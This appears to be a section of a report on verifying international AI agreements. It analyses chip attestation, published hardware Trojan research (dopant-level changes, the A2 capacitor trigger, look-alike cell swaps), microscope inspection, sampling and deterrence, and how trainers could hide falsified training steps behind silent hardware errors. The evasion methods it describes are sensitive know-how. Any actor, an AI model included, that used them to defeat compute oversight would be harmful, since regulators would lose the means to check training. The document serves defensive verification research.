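Location checks can measure how long a device takes to answer a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a device that answers within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres. This can show that an exported chip has not left a country. It offers little protection against a forged traffic record, because the trainer can run the forging program in the same building as the card. Distinguishing two machines 10 metres apart would require timing accurate to about 100 billionths of a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone with a chip's private key could also fake its location.

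Other schemes record who controls a machine. AMD offers cloud companies keys that identify their servers, and Intel has proposed letting any owner sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. A blockchain project called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to check machines one by one, which is hard to do at scale. In *TEE Anchor*, which works with several makers' processors, an organisation signs a certificate for each chip's permanent identifier, and whoever checks an attestation compares this identifier with the one in the maker's certificate. On an Intel TDX server, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

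These schemes would prevent a trainer from passing off an outside machine as one in a trusted data centre. But they assume that the organisation keeps attackers away from its own machines, and Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to them. So the auditor could not rely on a certificate from the trainer. The auditor or a neutral body would have to inspect each card, issue the certificate and make sure that nobody broke into the card afterwards.

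*TEE Anchor* checks the chip's identifier because attestation keys change with each update. However, someone with the maker's certifying key could attach a registered card's identifier to a new key and still pass the check. The auditor's own certificate, suggested earlier for BlueField-3, should therefore cover the card's permanent public key. The card could use the matching private key to approve its temporary signing keys, and the auditor would reject any without that approval.

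The maker could still have a copy of the permanent private key. Sakurai says that makers of TEE processors know either the attestation key or the secret behind it, and the Ritual engineer speculates in a review that a government could force Intel or AMD to hand over such secrets. A trainer with a copy of a card's permanent key could forge reports that match the auditor's certificate without breaking into the card. Generating the key in front of inspectors, as proposed earlier, would prevent the maker from having a copy if the card's circuits are sound. The key would then have to stay secret for as long as the trainer owns the card.

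## Whether modified cards would be found, and whether that deters

An auditor could take some of the trainer's cards apart and compare their chips with the approved design, since nobody can judge from the outside whether a card's circuits are sound. Finding a modified card would cast doubt on the traffic record, and the risk of discovery might deter a trainer from tampering. Both benefits depend on how well auditors can recognise a hidden change.

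### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Manufacturers test chips for defects before selling them, but a well-made Trojan leaves the chip working normally. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) describe Trojans that change only the doping of existing transistors and add no transistors or wires.

One target followed the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which should produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers. Like the weakened key generator described earlier, the altered version left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. With 2^32 possibilities, the output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. The altered circuit could also pass the self-test that the generator runs at power-up.

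For the second Trojan, the researchers altered an encryption circuit so that its power use revealed the secret key to anyone who knew what to look for. The change did not make the circuit more vulnerable to the common power-measurement attacks they tried. A trainer could take its time making such measurements on its own cards. The researchers demonstrated both Trojans in chip layouts and simulations but did not manufacture them.

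Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, manufactured a processor containing a Trojan. The trigger can be as small as one extra gate. It contains a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a certain wire switches, then slowly leaks it. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but a program written for the purpose can fill it and gain full control of the processor.

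The Trojan worked in all ten chips the researchers tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. It took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, and none of five ordinary programs set it off. In simulations, the trigger drew at most about half a microwatt, while the processor's measured power use varied by up to three microwatts in either direction. One of the tiered testing schemes described earlier would start with a quick power measurement of every card, which would probably miss a Trojan this small.

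Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two kinds of Trojan. Doping changes are very hard to see, but they can only reuse existing circuits. This makes an elaborate trigger difficult to build, so ordinary tests are more likely to set the Trojan off. Tests are unlikely to activate A2's trigger, but A2 adds transistors that a microscope could reveal.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

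In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an electron microscope can find such changes. They removed the silicon from the back of four chips, photographed the lowest layer, and had software compare every logic cell with the design files. A logic cell is a standard building block that performs a simple operation, such as reversing a signal.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not add Trojans to the chips, which were already finished, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. Each chip had ten differences, four added cells and six replaced ones, among 3.4 million cells in total.

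The searchers found 37 of the 40 differences, including all 16 added cells. They also had 517 false alarms, 161 of which came from dust or debris. On the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The three differences they missed were all replaced cells on that chip.

The misses had two possible explanations. The photographs might have been too poor, or the cells themselves might look too similar. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same photographs again to find out. They used the positions of the vias, vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. This time the software found all 24 replaced cells:

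| Process | Logic cells | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The table counts false alarms only for replaced cells. The 65-nanometre figure is high because the software misidentified bright flaws in the photographs as vias.

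The better score is only partly reassuring, because the 24 replacements were random. Dorschel and colleagues also searched for pairs of cells that do different things but have the same pattern of vias, and found five at 28 nanometres and one each at 40 and 90. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. These pairs would look the same even in sharper photographs of the same kind.

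To show what an attacker could do, the researchers designed a small processor for the 28-nanometre process and swapped two cells for their opposites, which made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The swap needed no new wiring, and the photographs would not have revealed it. Secure boot on a network card also ends in a yes-or-no decision, so a similar swap might make a card accept firmware it should refuse.

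A chip designer can prevent this by excluding the cell types involved. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine from their 28-nanometre design, the chip grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. Any cell that an attacker swapped in later would then look different from the one in the design. But this has to be done before manufacture, so it cannot help with cards that trainers already own.

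### What an inspection needs and what it leaves out

The inspectors need the chip's confidential layout, and their inspection destroys the chip. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but imaging at this level of detail has so far required a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is easier but shows less.

Photographing is also slow. The 28-nanometre chip, with an area of just under one square millimetre, took about 36 hours to photograph. At that rate, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for about 156 days. A purpose-built microscope might be faster, but the chip in a leading SmartNIC has finer features. The separate hashing chip suggested earlier would be much easier to inspect. If each of its roughly 10 million gates took as long to photograph as one cell in the experiment, the whole chip would take about ten days.

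The results are also weak evidence about the most advanced chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as they shrink, but they had only one 28-nanometre design to study and nothing newer.

Doping changes remain hard to detect at any size. Special microscope techniques can reveal them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting uniformly good images across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. They recommend these techniques only where the required assurance justifies the expense.

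Comparing photographs of a chip with its design files cannot expose a Trojan that is already in the files, because the two will match. Reviewers have to look for it in the design itself, and AI tools are beginning to help. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools and tries an automated workflow on one block of an open-source NVIDIA AI accelerator. The AI identified what needed protecting, proposed a weakness and wrote tests for it. In simulation, 30 of 31 requests reached the accelerator's internal units without any check on who had sent them.

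Whether that is a real vulnerability depends on the rest of the chip, and Hasan and colleagues warn that engineers must confirm an AI tool's findings by simulation or formal proof. Similar tools could help both sides search a published SmartNIC design, but they examine the design before manufacture, so they cannot show that the foundry followed it.

### How many cards to inspect

An auditor who must destroy a chip to examine it can look at only some of them. Suppose the trainer has 10,000 cards and has modified K of them. The auditor picks n cards at random, and each inspection recognises a modified card with probability s. The chance of finding none is roughly:

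(1 − s·n/10,000)^K

This gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one modified card:

| Chance that an inspection recognises a modified card | 100 modified cards | 10 modified cards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 295 | About 2,600 |
| 50% | About 590 | About 5,200 |
| 10% | About 2,950 | Impossible |

If ten of the 10,000 cards were modified and inspectors had a 10% chance of recognising each one, inspecting every card would give only a 65% chance of finding at least one, and would leave the trainer with no cards.

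Inspections are much more likely to detect the hidden job described earlier, because a trainer that wants to hide a lot of computing has to modify many cards. If 500 of 2,000 servers have a modified card, 11 perfect inspections give a 96% chance of finding at least one. Losing 11 cards would matter little to a large data centre. Photographing them at the rate above would take one microscope almost five years, so the auditor would need several microscopes or have to examine only the parts of each chip that handle keys, firmware and hashing.

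Sampling finds only altered hardware. Examining the cards under a microscope would not reveal that a trainer had copied their keys, exploited a firmware flaw or run a cable around them.

#### When more inspections do not help

The table is based on the assumption that each inspection is a separate chance to notice the Trojan. The look-alike cells suggest that this is often wrong. An auditor who cannot tell two cells apart in photographs of one card cannot tell them apart in photographs of the next. If there is a 50% chance that the auditor's method cannot detect a particular Trojan at all, the chance of finding it is at most 50%, however many cards the auditor destroys. Using a second method on a few cards, such as dopant-sensitive imaging, would raise the chance of finding the Trojan more than another hundred inspections with the first method.

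Comparing cards with one another won't reveal a flaw they all share, because every card would have the same circuits and similar power use. Engineers often compare suspect chips with a "golden chip" that they have verified to be free of Trojans. Becker and colleagues point out that someone who cannot see doping changes cannot verify that any chip is free of Trojans, so most tests that rely on a golden chip stop working.

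If the foundry put the same visible Trojan in all 10,000 cards, one good comparison with the approved design would expose it, but no number of comparisons would expose a Trojan that the card's designer had put in the approved design itself.

### How arms-control inspectors choose equipment

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with the instruments they use to examine warheads. The host worries that an instrument might record secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a false reading. One solution is to build extra copies of the instrument. The two sides then choose at random which copies to use for the inspection and which to take apart. Anyone who wants to rig the measurement must alter many copies, and each alteration raises the risk of discovery.

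For network cards, each side could draw a few from a common pool after delivery to examine, and the trainer would install the rest. The draw has to be unpredictable, perhaps using the coin-flip protocol described earlier, and guards have to watch the remaining cards until technicians install them. Otherwise the trainer could swap in modified cards after the auditor has examined good ones. Repairs would need the same procedure, since any replacement card could also be modified.

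Another approach is to use parts whose makers could not have known how they would be used. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a warhead-measuring device they built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. The processor's makers are very unlikely to have hidden a function that would interfere with a warhead inspection more than 40 years later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, so inspectors can examine all of them.

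Such a processor is far too slow to hash network traffic. It runs at about one million cycles per second, so even if it could hash one byte per cycle, keeping up with 50 gigabytes per second would take 50,000 of them. But it could compare short hashes, which might be useful if several redundant devices recorded the same traffic and neither side trusted the other's computer to compare the devices' results.

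The same reasoning slightly favours network cards already in service. A manufacturer that made a card before anyone had proposed using it to check AI training had little reason to add a Trojan for falsifying those checks. This advantage is temporary, because trainers will replace these cards with ones whose makers know about the scheme. It also doesn't extend to the hashing firmware, which would be new, or to general-purpose Trojans that leak keys, which would have been worth adding at any time.

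### Whether the risk of discovery deters

The earlier argument that verification need not be unbreakable has a more precise form in cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call the guaranteed probability of catching a cheat the deterrence factor. A trainer that weighs gains against losses should stay honest if:

p · C > G

Here p is the probability of detection, C is the penalty to the trainer when the auditor catches it, and G is what the trainer gains by cheating. A penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating when p is 95%, but it has to be more than 20 times the gain when p is 5%.

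For modified cards, p is the probability that the auditor picks a modified card, recognises the change, and convinces whoever imposes the penalty that the trainer was responsible. If the probabilities of these three steps are 95%, 50% and 30%, p is about 14%, and the penalty has to be about seven times the gain to deter the trainer. A regulator might be able to threaten a company with a penalty that large, particularly if its managers could go to prison. But a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a hidden model may not fear any penalty that other states can impose.

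#### Attackers can rehearse

In Aumann and Lindell's protocols, a mathematical proof guarantees the deterrence factor whatever the cheater does. The microscope experiments detected 37 of 40 changes (92.5%), but an auditor is not guaranteed to catch the same share of real Trojans, because an attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

The attacker can also practise by buying cards of the same model, altering them and examining them as an auditor would. It can then use only the changes that pass. Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. published their software, which helps defenders improve it but also lets attackers test against it. A covert adversary that has rehearsed successfully will estimate p as close to zero and go ahead.

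The auditor's best response is to inspect in ways the attacker cannot rehearse. The auditor can pick cards at random, since the attacker cannot learn which cards will be picked by practising on replicas. The auditor can also keep some inspection methods secret, although the trainer may then reject a finding it cannot check.

A third option is to keep the photographs and some untouched cards for later analysis. The 2026 analysis used the same photographs as the 2023 analysis and found the three changes it had missed. Although a trainer can test its modifications against today's methods, it can't test them against those of three years from now. Late discovery would still matter to a company that remained liable, but less to a state that had already gained what it wanted from the model.

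#### A backdoor can look like a mistake

Even a clear finding may not show who is to blame. If a few cards contain a cell that the others lack, the difference is probably not an accident, but the culprit could be the foundry, a carrier, the trainer or an intelligence agency that wants to discredit the trainer. The trainer could also claim that the auditor altered the card or misread the photographs. Inspection destroys the card, which is the best evidence, and if the Trojan is rare, there may be no second example to examine. Both sides should therefore witness the selection and the imaging.

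If every card contains the flaw, its maker can call it a design error. An honest engineer could, for example, mistakenly use a cell where its opposite belongs. Firmware flaws are even harder to judge, because a deliberate one can look just like the accidental ones that companies fix every month.

One solution is to penalize the flaw itself, whether or not anyone can prove intent. The auditor could reject all records from the affected cards and require the trainer to accept closer inspection or repeat part of the work. This makes a penalty more likely, but honest trainers will also be penalized when their suppliers make mistakes, so they are unlikely to agree to a severe penalty. The largest deterrent may be commercial, because a card maker that customers suspected of planting a backdoor could lose sales around the world even if nobody proved intent.

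#### Silent hardware errors

Processors also sometimes return wrong results by accident without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that this happens once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, which took around 10 million GPU-hours, would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. An auditor who examines one of these errors in isolation cannot distinguish it from tampering.

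The errors matter because the protocol relies on exact repetition. When the trainer reruns an affected step, the error does not recur, so the new values do not match the ones it committed to. Suppose an honest trainer's run has 100,000 steps, each error spoils one of them, and the auditor samples 1,000. With 100 errors in the run, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one spoiled step. With 1,000 errors, this is almost certain, and the sample will include about ten spoiled steps on average. If the auditor rejected every run with a mismatch, most honest trainers would fail.

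The auditor therefore has to allow some mismatches, and a trainer could exploit the allowance. If honest runs average 10 mismatches, a limit of 20 lets about 99.8% of them pass. A trainer that also falsified 1% of its steps would average 20 mismatches and pass more than half the time. If honest steps never mismatched, the auditor could allow none, and that trainer's chance of passing with the same sample would be about 1 in 23,000.

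Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing accidents from tampering as an open problem. Accidental errors should be random or have known causes, such as a failing memory chip or overheating, while tampering might show a pattern that serves the trainer. But a careful trainer could make its changes look random. Nobody can design a reliable test without better data on how, and how often, current chips fail.

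How much this matters depends on the rule. A trainer could slip a small amount of forbidden data into 1% of its steps and blame the hardware for the mismatches. If it falsified 5% of the steps, it would average about 60 mismatches and have almost no chance of staying under the limit. A few hundred random errors could not explain why the cards in 500 servers failed to record three months of training.
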